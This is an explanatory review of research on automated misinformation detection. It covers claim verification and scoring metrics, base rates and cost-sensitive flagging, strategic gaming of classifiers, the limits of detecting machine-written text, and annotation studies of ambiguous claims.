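# Automated misinformation detection: the state of research and the obstacles of ambiguous language and deliberate deception

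## What automated detection looks for and how it is scored

Automated misinformation detection uses software to find false or misleading content online, as well as the organised campaigns and frauds that often spread it. Fact-checking organisations use it to pick out claims worth checking, and platforms such as Facebook use it to decide which posts and accounts need attention. The main reason to automate some of this work is speed. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* that a fact-check can take a journalist several days, while some viral claims get more than half of their spread within ten minutes of first being posted.

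Two difficulties recur in the research. A sentence often has no single checkable meaning, and professional deceivers change their methods once they learn what gets them caught.

### The targets

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Someone who forwards an outdated health claim in good faith is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive, such as a news story that a government invents to sway another country's election.

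Definitions of misinformation differ on whether intent matters. *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the UK government by Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reserves the word for falsehoods that people share without meaning to deceive. The 150 academics surveyed by Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* agreed on defining it as "false and misleading" but split over intent. In *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies left intent out of its definition of misinformation about science because intent belongs to the person sharing the information and is very hard to establish once many people have passed it on. The same report cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Policymakers tend to prefer definitions that include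 intent. Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, chose the word "disinformation" for their survey partly because intent and harm give a government firmer grounds to intervene.

The committee's reason is difficult to avoid for anyone building a detector, because a deliberate fabrication can reach most of its readers through people who believe it, with its wording unchanged. Evidence of intent does sometimes exist. Baird and colleagues mention the legal record on the tobacco industry, and research that infers deception from inconsistencies between what a speaker says, does and has evidence for. But an investigator has to collect that evidence about the speaker over time, and a program that receives only one post doesn't have it.

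The word "misleading" causes a separate problem because a statement can mislead without being false. Banerjee and Ray (2021), in *Diagnosis, Prevention, and Cure for Misinformation*, distinguish the speaker's intent, the literal falsity of the statement and its effect on the listener, and show that these don't always occur together. In their example, a painter's friend admires a new picture on her wall and says it is perhaps her best work. The picture came from a shop, but she replies "Thank you." She has said nothing false, but he leaves believing that she painted it.

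Astroturfing is a hidden organiser's campaign made to look like spontaneous support from many independent people. The name refers to artificial grass, because the grassroots support is fake. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) recounts an early case on Twitter, in which nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. Even if the website had been accurate, the accounts would still have deceived readers about who was talking and how many of them there were. Platforms use a broader term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that act together while hiding who they are or that they are linked.

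Finally, fraud is deception for money or other gain at the victim's expense. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 5,000 Instagram accounts from Uganda that posed as charities and asked for donations. Fraud and astroturfing overlap in paid reviews. *Serf and Turf* (2011) describes how a customer, such as a new restaurant, pays an agent, who distributes small tasks to a crowd of workers. Each worker sends back a screenshot or link to the fake review as proof.

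These targets call for different units of analysis. To find misinformation, a system examines a claim or a post. To find astroturfing, it has to examine a group of accounts, because any single account may look like an ordinary enthusiast. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) link two accounts whenever both post the same message within a short window, such as a minute, and then check whether the linked accounts form a large cluster. They first used the method to study a South Korean secret service campaign in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019). For fraud, the unit is usually an offer, a review or a transaction. A fake charity's appeal can match a real one word for word and differ only in where the money goes.

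A detection system can have nothing to analyze if it examines the wrong unit, such as claims instead of accounts. Meta reports removing about 575,000 accounts that were mass-produced in Pakistan and mostly dormant. It believes someone was keeping them for later use because older accounts look more trustworthy. Most had made no claims to fact-check.

### The signals

A detection system can check a claim against evidence, such as documents, statistics or earlier fact-checks. It can analyse wording, on the theory that false texts differ in style from true ones. It can consider the source, for example the record of the website a post links to. It can track how a message spreads, including how other users reply to it and pass it on. It can also examine account behaviour, such as when accounts post, how similar their posts are and whether the accounts were created in bulk.

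Only evidence bears directly on truth. The other signals are correlates, which work as long as false content or the people behind it differ from the rest on the feature being measured. Banerjee and Ray note that people who spread misinformation already imitate the neutral style of truthful writers, which takes little effort. Behaviour is probably harder to disguise, since a campaign that stops posting in unison needs more labour to produce the same volume. Meta similarly says that behavioural and technical signals catch deceptive networks however convincing their AI-written posts have become. But Meta is judging its own defences, and it adds that the defenders' advantage will probably not last.

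### Verdicts and entailment

Systems that do work from evidence perform claim verification, which means judging whether the evidence supports a claim. Most datasets use three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a set of 4,568 real claims taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a fourth, conflicting evidence. This label covers both claims on which reliable sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

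The label "not enough evidence" means only that the checker found nothing that settles the claim. It is easy to misread as a mild form of "refuted", but many true claims receive it. Where governments do not publish reliable statistics, claims about whole subjects get this label.

The verdict depends on whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that a reader who accepts the evidence would conclude that the claim is true. For example, if the claim is that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, an official table showing 3% growth entails it, so the verdict is "supported", while a table showing 1% contradicts it, so the verdict is "refuted". A report that demand grew in Asia neither entails nor contradicts the claim, so it justifies neither verdict.

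The definition deliberately relies on a reader's judgment, because strict logic would settle very few real claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, when the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. An overnight jump of 17 percentage points is logically possible, but any sensible reader would rule it out, and the dataset allows annotators (the people who label the examples) to do the same.

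Entailment also requires the claim to have a clear meaning. "Unemployment is rising" is unclear without a country and a period, so the *AVERITEC* annotators first rewrote each claim with the missing context. The date of the evidence also matters, because a claim about infection rates may be wrong one week and right the next. The annotators could search only for documents from before the claim appeared. This restriction was imperfect because search engines sometimes get publication dates wrong, and in one part of the data about 6% of answers still came from fact-checking sites.

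### Scores

Suppose a system examines 1,000 posts, of which 100 are truly misleading. These invented counts show what happened:

| | System flags | System does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not misleading | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad: 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of truly bad items that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. A system can buy either one with the other, since flagging everything gives perfect recall and flagging only the most blatant case gives near-perfect precision. F1 therefore combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

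F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

The survey *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2024) found that F1 was the most common measure in the field. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. For "not misleading", precision is 860 of 880 and recall is 860 of 900, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Averaging this with the F1 for "misleading" gives a macro-F1 of 0.85.

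Simple accuracy, the share of all items that the system gets right, would be 94% here, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Accuracy can mislead on *AVERITEC* too, because journalists mostly choose to check claims that look false. In its test portion, 62.0% of claims are refuted, 25.5% supported, 6.3% conflicting and 6.2% short of evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 62% but a macro-F1 of only 0.19, since it would score zero on the other three labels. Macro-F1 gives the rare labels the same weight as the common one, which is a good reason to prefer it when the difficult claims are the rare ones.

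None of these scores carries over reliably from one collection to another. Precision in particular falls when the items a system is meant to detect become rarer, and a recall of 0.80 on accounts does not indicate how many false claims the system would find.

All of them also take the "truly misleading" column for granted. In practice that column comes from people with labels to hand out, so researchers measure how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

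kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The same table can show how kappa is calculated if its rows and columns now stand for two human annotators. They agree on 80 + 860 of the 1,000 posts, so observed agreement is 0.94. One calls 10% of posts misleading and the other 12%. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said "misleading" 1.2% of the time and "not misleading" 79.2% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.804. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

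Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators re-annotate 100 claims and reported a kappa of 0.619. Their variant of kappa sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels, so the figure implies that the two sets of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs, is 0.503 for the same answers. Both numbers are correct, so anyone comparing kappas across studies has to check which variant each study used.

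Three in ten verdicts changed when a second group of annotators did the work. Some of those changes must come from the annotators finding different evidence, since the second group did its own search. The share would probably be larger for claims in general, because the project had already discarded any claim on which its annotators twice failed to agree. A system that scores far above human agreement on such data may have learned the habits of one group of annotators as well as the task.

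### From hand-picked features to web search

Early systems relied heavily on people's ideas of what a suspicious or important sentence looks like. ClaimBuster, from the mid-2010s, was the first to pick out claims worth checking. It learned from sentences that people had labelled, using features its designers chose, such as sentiment, names, parts of speech and length. Early verification systems often judged a claim from its own words, with no outside evidence. In FEVER, a public competition launched in 2018, systems had to find relevant sentences in Wikipedia and then decide whether they supported or refuted the claim. Researchers soon built such systems on BERT and similar models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being tuned to a task. By the time of *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), retrieving evidence had become standard. One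 team sent the claim to Google word for word and took the first ten results. Large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text that generate and analyse language, then took over more of the process, and current work concerns models that run their own searches. *OpenFC* (2026) treats checking on the open web as a policy for a model to learn. *CommunityFact* (2026) tests web-search models in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, and compares the sources they cite with those in Community Notes, X's system of user-written notes on posts.

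### Why the automation is partial

Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, describe the field's goal as reducing the human burden of judging claims, a more modest aim than replacing the human judge. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the work into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. An organisation can automate any of these without the others.

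Fact-checkers have mostly wanted the first two. The charity Full Fact interviewed professionals from 24 organisations around 2020, and Nakov and colleagues report that most did not expect tools to automate verification in the foreseeable future. Some thought the intuition involved could never be automated. That forecast now looks wrong, because LLMs can search the web and return verdicts with citations. The other reason Nakov and colleagues give has held up better. A fact-checker's influence depends on readers' trust, which one wrong verdict can damage. Many claims also need an explanation of what is partly right about them more than a label.

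Meta lets AI systems carry out some enforcement without human involvement, for example against a terrorist network in Colombia, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company starting to deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement generally. Removing a copy of an account that investigators have already identified is a much narrower decision, with a clearer test, than ruling on a disputed claim. Baird and colleagues warn that false information can be hard to tell from legitimate opinion, so aggressive moderation may suppress dissent.

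## What theory says about base rates and adapting opponents

The base rate is the share of bad items in a collection. When it is low, even a detector that did well in testing can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a platform runs a detector over 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are misleading. The detector has a recall of 95%, so it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 misleading posts. Its false-alarm rate (the share of good posts that it flags) is 5%, so it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 good posts. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged posts are misleading, a precision of about 16%.

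With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a post is misleading are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-alarm rate (r ÷ f), which here is 19. The new odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. Better recall hardly helps, since even 100% recall would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 90% precision, a flag has to multiply the odds by 891. At 95% recall, that requires a false-alarm rate near 0.11%, about 47 times lower than the original 5%.

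Running a second detector on the flagged posts would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep 9,025 bad posts and 2,475 good ones, a precision of 78%. But two detectors trained on similar data will probably misclassify the same satire and quoted rumours, so the real gain would be smaller.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did this calculation for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them with traces of an intrusion. Even if the software caught every trace and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. He was concerned about the people who have to answer the alarms, because research on control rooms in power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators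 stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

### Where the base rate comes from

The 1% figure is only an illustration. For *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues had professional fact-checkers label posts collected in spring 2025 from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The table applies the same imaginary detector to three of their platform prevalence figures.

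| Collection | Share misleading | Precision at 95% recall and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 1% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 1.3% | 20% |
| X | 8.7% | 64% |
| TikTok | 20.1% | 83% |
| Test set with equal halves | 50% | 95% |

These shares are high partly because of how the researchers drew the sample. They included only posts about public affairs, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, gave more weight to posts with more views, and on most platforms found posts through search keywords, about half of which were ambiguous or linked to misinformation. The shares would be lower among all posts. They are also uncertain. Allowing for the choice of keywords, Amarasinghe and colleagues put X's share between 5.9% and 14.0%, and over that range the same detector's precision runs from 54% to 76%.

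The table assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed from one collection to the next, and that they were measured properly. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case where the second assumption can be checked. Its detector scans the price of stock-index futures for the sudden move that follows an economic announcement, and official calendars show whether there was an announcement. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every candidate was a real event and precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, about 10% were real and precision was 18%, far below the 95.5% average of the first two figures.

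The detector required a price move ten times the typical one-second fluctuation, but it measured the move over two minutes. Prices often move that far by chance in two minutes, so the detector fired on about 36% of pure noise. The first collection could not reveal this flaw because the Federal Reserve's calendar contained no non-events. Fact-checking benchmarks have a milder form of this weakness. Supported claims are a minority in *AVERITEC*, and a journalist thought each of them worth checking, so a good score there is weak evidence about how often a system would reject the ordinary true statements that are common on a platform.

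### When a flag is worth its cost

Is 16% precision acceptable? It depends on what a flag does to a post. Let p be the probability that a post is misleading, c_FP the cost of flagging a good post, and c_FN the cost of missing a misleading one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging goes wrong only if the post is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the post alone goes wrong only if it is misleading, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

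(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrong flag is as harmful as a miss, the probability threshold for flagging is 0.5. If it is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. An advertising platform that bans suspected scammers only when it is nearly certain is applying this kind of rule, explicitly or implicitly.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalizes the rule to include the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Under the general rule, the better decision can go against the more probable answer. In his credit-card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, refusal is therefore the better choice once the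 probability of fraud passes about 4%. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40%.

In the earlier example of a million posts, if a flag means removal and a wrong removal does 19 times as much harm as a missed post, the detector's 49,500 wrong removals and 500 misses do as much harm as 941,000 missed posts (49,500 × 19 + 500). Switching the detector off would do as much harm as 10,000. If a flag instead only sends the post to a human reviewer, and a needless review does a twentieth as much harm as a miss, the total is 2,975. The same detector therefore does about 94 times as much harm as no detector when it removes posts, but prevents most of the harm when it only selects posts for review. This is probably the best theoretical reason to automate the search for suspect posts before automating the decision about them.

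The rule works only if p is accurate for the stream being checked. Software trained on a set that is half misinformation may give a post a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Elkan's correction for a new base rate multiplies these odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. If 1% of the stream is misinformation, that ratio is 1/99, and the corrected probability is 16%. For the corrected probability to reach 95%, the software would need to output a score above 0.999.

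The 19 depends on a judgment about how bad it is to delete a true post. People who disagree about that will want different thresholds, and a better detector won't settle their disagreement, although it would leave fewer doubtful posts to argue about.

### Opponents who pay to pass

Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of misleading posts has changed since training, and that misleading and good posts each look the same as before. An opponent who knows about the detector will deliberately break that assumption.

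*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early paper to treat detection against an adapting opponent as a game, using email spam as its example. Its first filter added up the evidence from each word in a message. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one for each word he added, so he would pad a message with innocent words if about 20 or fewer were enough. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before padding and all 481 after it. A second filter was built to expect padding. For each innocent-looking message, it added up the probability of all the spam that the spammer could have turned into that message by adding few enough words to make it worthwhile, and it missed 93.

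This complete recovery is artificial, because each player knew the other's costs and the filter knew exactly which trick to expect. Dalvi and colleagues call such knowledge unlikely in practice. When they let the spammer swap words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the prepared one missed 164. When they repeated the game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer's padding words came to look suspicious, so he dropped them, which made them look innocent again.

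*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the general problem as a game between two players. The first publishes a classifier and commits to using it. The second sees the classifier and can change his own features before he is classified. He does so only if the lowest cost of changing them enough to pass is less than the value of passing. In the paper's example, a school notices that good students come from homes with many books and starts admitting on that basis. Parents then fill their attics with unread books. The school wants to classify people correctly by the features they had before they began to game the classifier.

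Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. The problem is much easier when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has a cost that doesn't depend on the route to it, as with books. The best classifier is then always a threshold, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes, so a single scale is enough to show what happens.

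Suppose a platform gives every account a trust score from 0 to 100 and lets through those that score at least 60. Honest accounts' scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100, and dishonest accounts score below 60. Raising a score costs one unit per point, and getting through is worth 15 units to a dishonest account. Every dishonest account above 45 will therefore raise its score to 60, which makes the platform's effective threshold 45.

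The platform can respond by raising the published threshold to 75. A dishonest account that starts below 60 would then have to spend more than 15 units to pass, so it gives up. The sorting is perfect again if honest users with scores between 60 and 75 raise their scores to the new threshold. They make up three-eighths of honest users, and they spend 7.5 units each on average to regain the standing they had before. The platform will block any who don't know about the score or don't make the effort.

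Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people must bear to pass. In the example it rises from 0 to about 2.8 units per honest account. They prove that, under mild conditions on costs (mainly that looking better always costs more than looking worse), raising the threshold never lowers the burden, and any threshold more accurate than the one that ignores gaming strictly increases it. A platform could stop partway, at a threshold of 70, where the burden is 1.25 units but the dishonest accounts between 55 and 60 pass.

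Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall more heavily on groups that start out with lower scores or find it harder to raise them. On a social platform, I expect these to be newcomers and people who write in an unusual dialect, though this extrapolates from a model they tested on credit scores. They also concede that real people seldom work out the perfect response to a classifier.

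A platform can also score accounts on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tried this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, basing the cost of changing each feature on the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a malicious link from a spam message, for example, defeats the purpose of sending it. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and when their cost estimates were somewhat off. However, the gaming followed their model, and they did not observe how real spammers would respond. It is still reasonable for a misinformation detector to give little weight to writing style, which is easy to copy, even if style predicts well in old data.

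Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because information about a classifier leaks and outsiders can often work out its rule by watching whom it accepts.

### Machine-written text

Language models make it very easy to imitate human writing. A theorem about detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human writing uses two quantities to describe how far this imitation can go.

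AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

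Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. For any set of texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that for every detector, however clever,

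AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the set of texts a detector flags at any given threshold. Recall is the probability that machine text falls in that set, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that human text does. These probabilities differ by at most TV, so recall is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV (and never more than 1). The area under that line is the bound.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, barely better than a coin flip. At a TV of 0.2, it is 0.68. The limits are even more discouraging when false alarms must be rare, because recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 11%. Catching 90% of machine text at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

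Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human writing and the output of a real model, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate it directly. Sadasivan and colleagues used a crude substitute, sorting all words and word fragments into five groups and comparing sequences of groups. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, came closer to ordinary web text. That fits their view that detection gets harder as models improve, but it is weak evidence about current models, which developers train to be helpful assistants and which need not write like the average web page. An opponent can, however, train a model specifically to imitate a particular group of people. A developer can also build a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) into a model's output, which raises the TV and with it the ceiling on detection.

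Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to a single text, since a platform checking whether an account is a bot can examine everything the account has posted. If human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n texts from each source approaches 1 as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number of posts required.

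For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.1, so a single toss gives almost no evidence of which coin you have. After 100 tosses, the number of heads separates them with an AUROC of about 0.92.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The second passage clearly helped, but the jump is suspiciously large. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so the way the researchers rebuilt the training data into pairs may explain some of the gain.

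*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and its critics are therefore compatible, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the dispute as one about how much text the detector has. A teacher judging one student essay is limited by the bound for a text of that length, but a platform may do better by pooling an account's 500 posts. The extra posts help only if they all come from one source, and they help less if they resemble one another (Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much less). The first condition fails if a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest. An organiser who spreads 500 posts over 500 accounts leaves only one post to judge on each, unless investigators can first link the accounts and pool their posts.

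### The price of evasion, and what origin has to do with truth

In all these games the theorist assumes a cost of evasion, and the conclusions are sensitive to it. Dalvi and colleagues chose 20 words, and Hardt and colleagues made an informed guess about lost revenue. Suppose that in the trust-score example a new tool cuts the opponent's cost from one unit per point to a tenth of a unit. A dishonest account with a score of 0 can now reach 100 for 10 units, which is less than the 15 it gains, so no threshold on the scale keeps it out. Raising the threshold now only hurts honest users without the tool, who still face the old cost. Whether real detectors are in this position depends on what scammers and propagandists spend in money and labour, but attack tests mostly measure how much accuracy a detector loses.

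A perfect detector of machine-written text would also do little to establish whether a text is true. Suppose that 2% of machine-written posts are misleading, compared with 1% of human-written ones. If a platform removed every machine-written post, 98% of the posts it removed would not be misleading, and many of them might come from people who used a model to translate or fix their grammar. Knowing whether a machine wrote a post matters much more in astroturfing, where the deception is about who is speaking.

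## Annotation studies of what a claim means

The calculations about base rates and costs assume that a post is either misleading or not, but some claims are true on one reading and false on another. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined a claim that Donald Trump "said, on his very first day in office, he would require" every American school to let people carry guns in classrooms. If the phrase about the first day refers to when Trump would impose the requirement, the claim reports a campaign promise, and PolitiFact rated it true. If the phrase refers to when he spoke, the claim is false, because he was still a candidate.

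To study claims like this, researchers ask several people to label the same text independently. When the labels differ, the researchers try to find out whether the annotators disagreed about the facts or about what the text means.

### Ways a claim can be unclear

Referential ambiguity means that readers cannot tell what a word refers to. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "They will update the policy next year", which nobody can check without knowing who "they" are, which policy the author means and when the author was writing. Structural ambiguity comes from the grammar, as with Trump's first day in office. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word or phrase with more than one sense. "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each is married to someone else.

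A vague claim, such as "Crime in this city is high", may have only one sense, but no sharp line separates the cases where it is true from those where it is false. An underspecified claim leaves out a detail that the verdict depends on. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, give the example that the legal drinking age is 18, which is true of the United Kingdom and false of the United States.

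Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness need different solutions. A checker can write out each reading of an ambiguous claim and judge the readings one by one. An underspecified claim needs the missing detail, which the surrounding text may supply. The annotators of *AVERITEC* tried to add this detail before they judged the claims. Vagueness is harder to fix. A checker can make a vague claim checkable by deciding that "high" means "above the national average", but the speaker never committed to that threshold and can reasonably say so.

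### Disagreement about the sentence

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built the AMBIENT benchmark to measure how much disagreement comes from ambiguity. Annotators read pairs of sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). These labels correspond closely to the verdicts supported, refuted and not enough evidence. An ambiguity counts only if it changes the label, so the researchers did not have to list every possible meaning of a sentence.

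The researchers wrote 142 of the sentence pairs themselves or took them from textbooks and older datasets. For the rest, they searched an existing dataset for pairs on which two annotators had disagreed, and prompted an early LLM to write new pairs on the same pattern. Thirty-seven linguistics students annotated the new pairs, two students to a pair. Each student chose every label that fitted some reasonable reading. If more than one label fitted, the student also rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each reading, so that only that reading remained. Some of the researchers then merged the two students' answers and added readings that both had missed.

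The finished benchmark has 1,645 pairs, and 35.2% of them have more than one label. That share comes from a deliberate search for ambiguity, so it doesn't measure how common ambiguity is on social media. Most of the ambiguities are not typical textbook examples. In a sample of 100, about 45% were pragmatic, meaning that the reading depends on what the speaker is using the words to do. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can break bad news or express a worry.

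In the main experiment with people, nine crowdworkers first gave each ambiguous pair a single label, as in an ordinary annotation project. They then saw only the ambiguous sentence and several interpretations of it, and said which were possible. One interpretation was a distractor that the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Finally, the crowdworkers labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the ambiguous sentence.

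Nine workers judged how the sentence "John and Anna are married" relates to "John and Anna are not a couple". Five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the first sentence said instead that they were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it said that both were married, seven chose neutral and two chose entailment. Across the ambiguous pairs, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.12, which is close to chance, to 0.67 after the sentences were rewritten. The workers accepted the true interpretations 96.7% of the time.

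Most of the disagreement on these pairs concerned which reading to label, and individual workers could see the other reading once shown it. They also accepted the distractor 46.7% of the time, although many distractors were fair paraphrases. The experiment is less informative about how well people notice a second reading unprompted, as a fact-checker must. When four of the researchers independently annotated the same 50 pairs, kappa was 0.65 for whether entailment was a possible label, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral. Even specialists looking for ambiguity miss some of it or see it where others don't.

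### Predicting the spread of labels

The AmbiFC dataset starts from yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, whereas the sentences in AMBIENT are mostly invented. In the first version of the work, Thorne and colleagues describe how crowdworkers rewrote each question as a statement, changing as few words as possible. Other workers then read sections of a relevant Wikipedia article, highlighted any sentence that would persuade them the claim was true or false, and gave a verdict on the whole section. Two people judged every section, and three more judged it if the first two had found evidence.

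One of the questions was whether sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The article lists them as separate varieties and says the sweet kind has added basil. A reader who cares about how hot the sausage is might call them the same, and a cook might not, without either of them misreading the article.

In the published version, *AmbiFC* (2024), Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that annotators' disagreement correlated strongly with particular features of the language, including underspecification and probabilistic reasoning, where the evidence makes a claim likely without settling it. They therefore argue against reducing the annotators' answers to a single label. If three of five annotators choose supported, one chooses refuted and one chooses neutral, the usual method records "supported" and discards the other two answers. A soft label records 60%, 20% and 20%, and the model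 learns to predict those proportions. The best system in their comparison used soft labels for both selecting evidence and predicting the verdict. Models trained on the ambiguous items also better handled the language features associated with disagreement.

A spread of labels is useful to an editor, since a 60–20–20 claim probably needs a human reader more than a unanimous one does. But the same spread can have different causes. The five-to-four split over John and Anna came from two readings, each with a fairly clear answer. A five-to-four split over whether crime is "high" could come from a single reading with a vague threshold, and careless annotators could produce the same split over a perfectly clear claim. Liu and colleagues make this objection to modelling uncertainty as disagreement, and prefer to write out the readings. Their method gives a fact-checker something to publish ("true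 if she means the promise, false if she means the date"), but it requires two trained annotators and a reviewer for each item. For large collections, a sensible compromise would be to predict the spread and write out readings only for the divided claims.

### Models and second readings

Liu and colleagues tested whether LLMs could write out the readings themselves. They gave several models four worked examples and asked them to disambiguate a new sentence and label each reading. Crowdworkers then judged 50 answers from each model. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 32% right, compared with about 90% for the linguists' own answers. That score may be generous, because models often just added a clause that stated or denied the conclusion without identifying what was ambiguous.

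In a simpler test, the models judged statements such as "this may mean X" and "this can only mean X" as true or false. GPT-4 scored 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 76% of the cases with two readings, it agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, took 40 ambiguous sentences and made 1,489 variants by swapping words or changing their order. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either of them might have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but replacing it with "book" removes it, because a book isn't used for seeing. Four small open models, asked directly whether the structural examples were ambiguous, were right between 36% and 53% of the time, and the highest-scoring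 model answered yes to nearly everything.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The probes were at least 90% accurate on some words, so the activations seemed to contain information that the models did not use in their answers. The evidence for this is thin, though. The researchers used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the probes worked best on the last noun and the final punctuation mark. In that set, a probe could separate the ambiguous sentences from the others almost perfectly just by recognising words for optical instruments, without detecting ambiguity in general.

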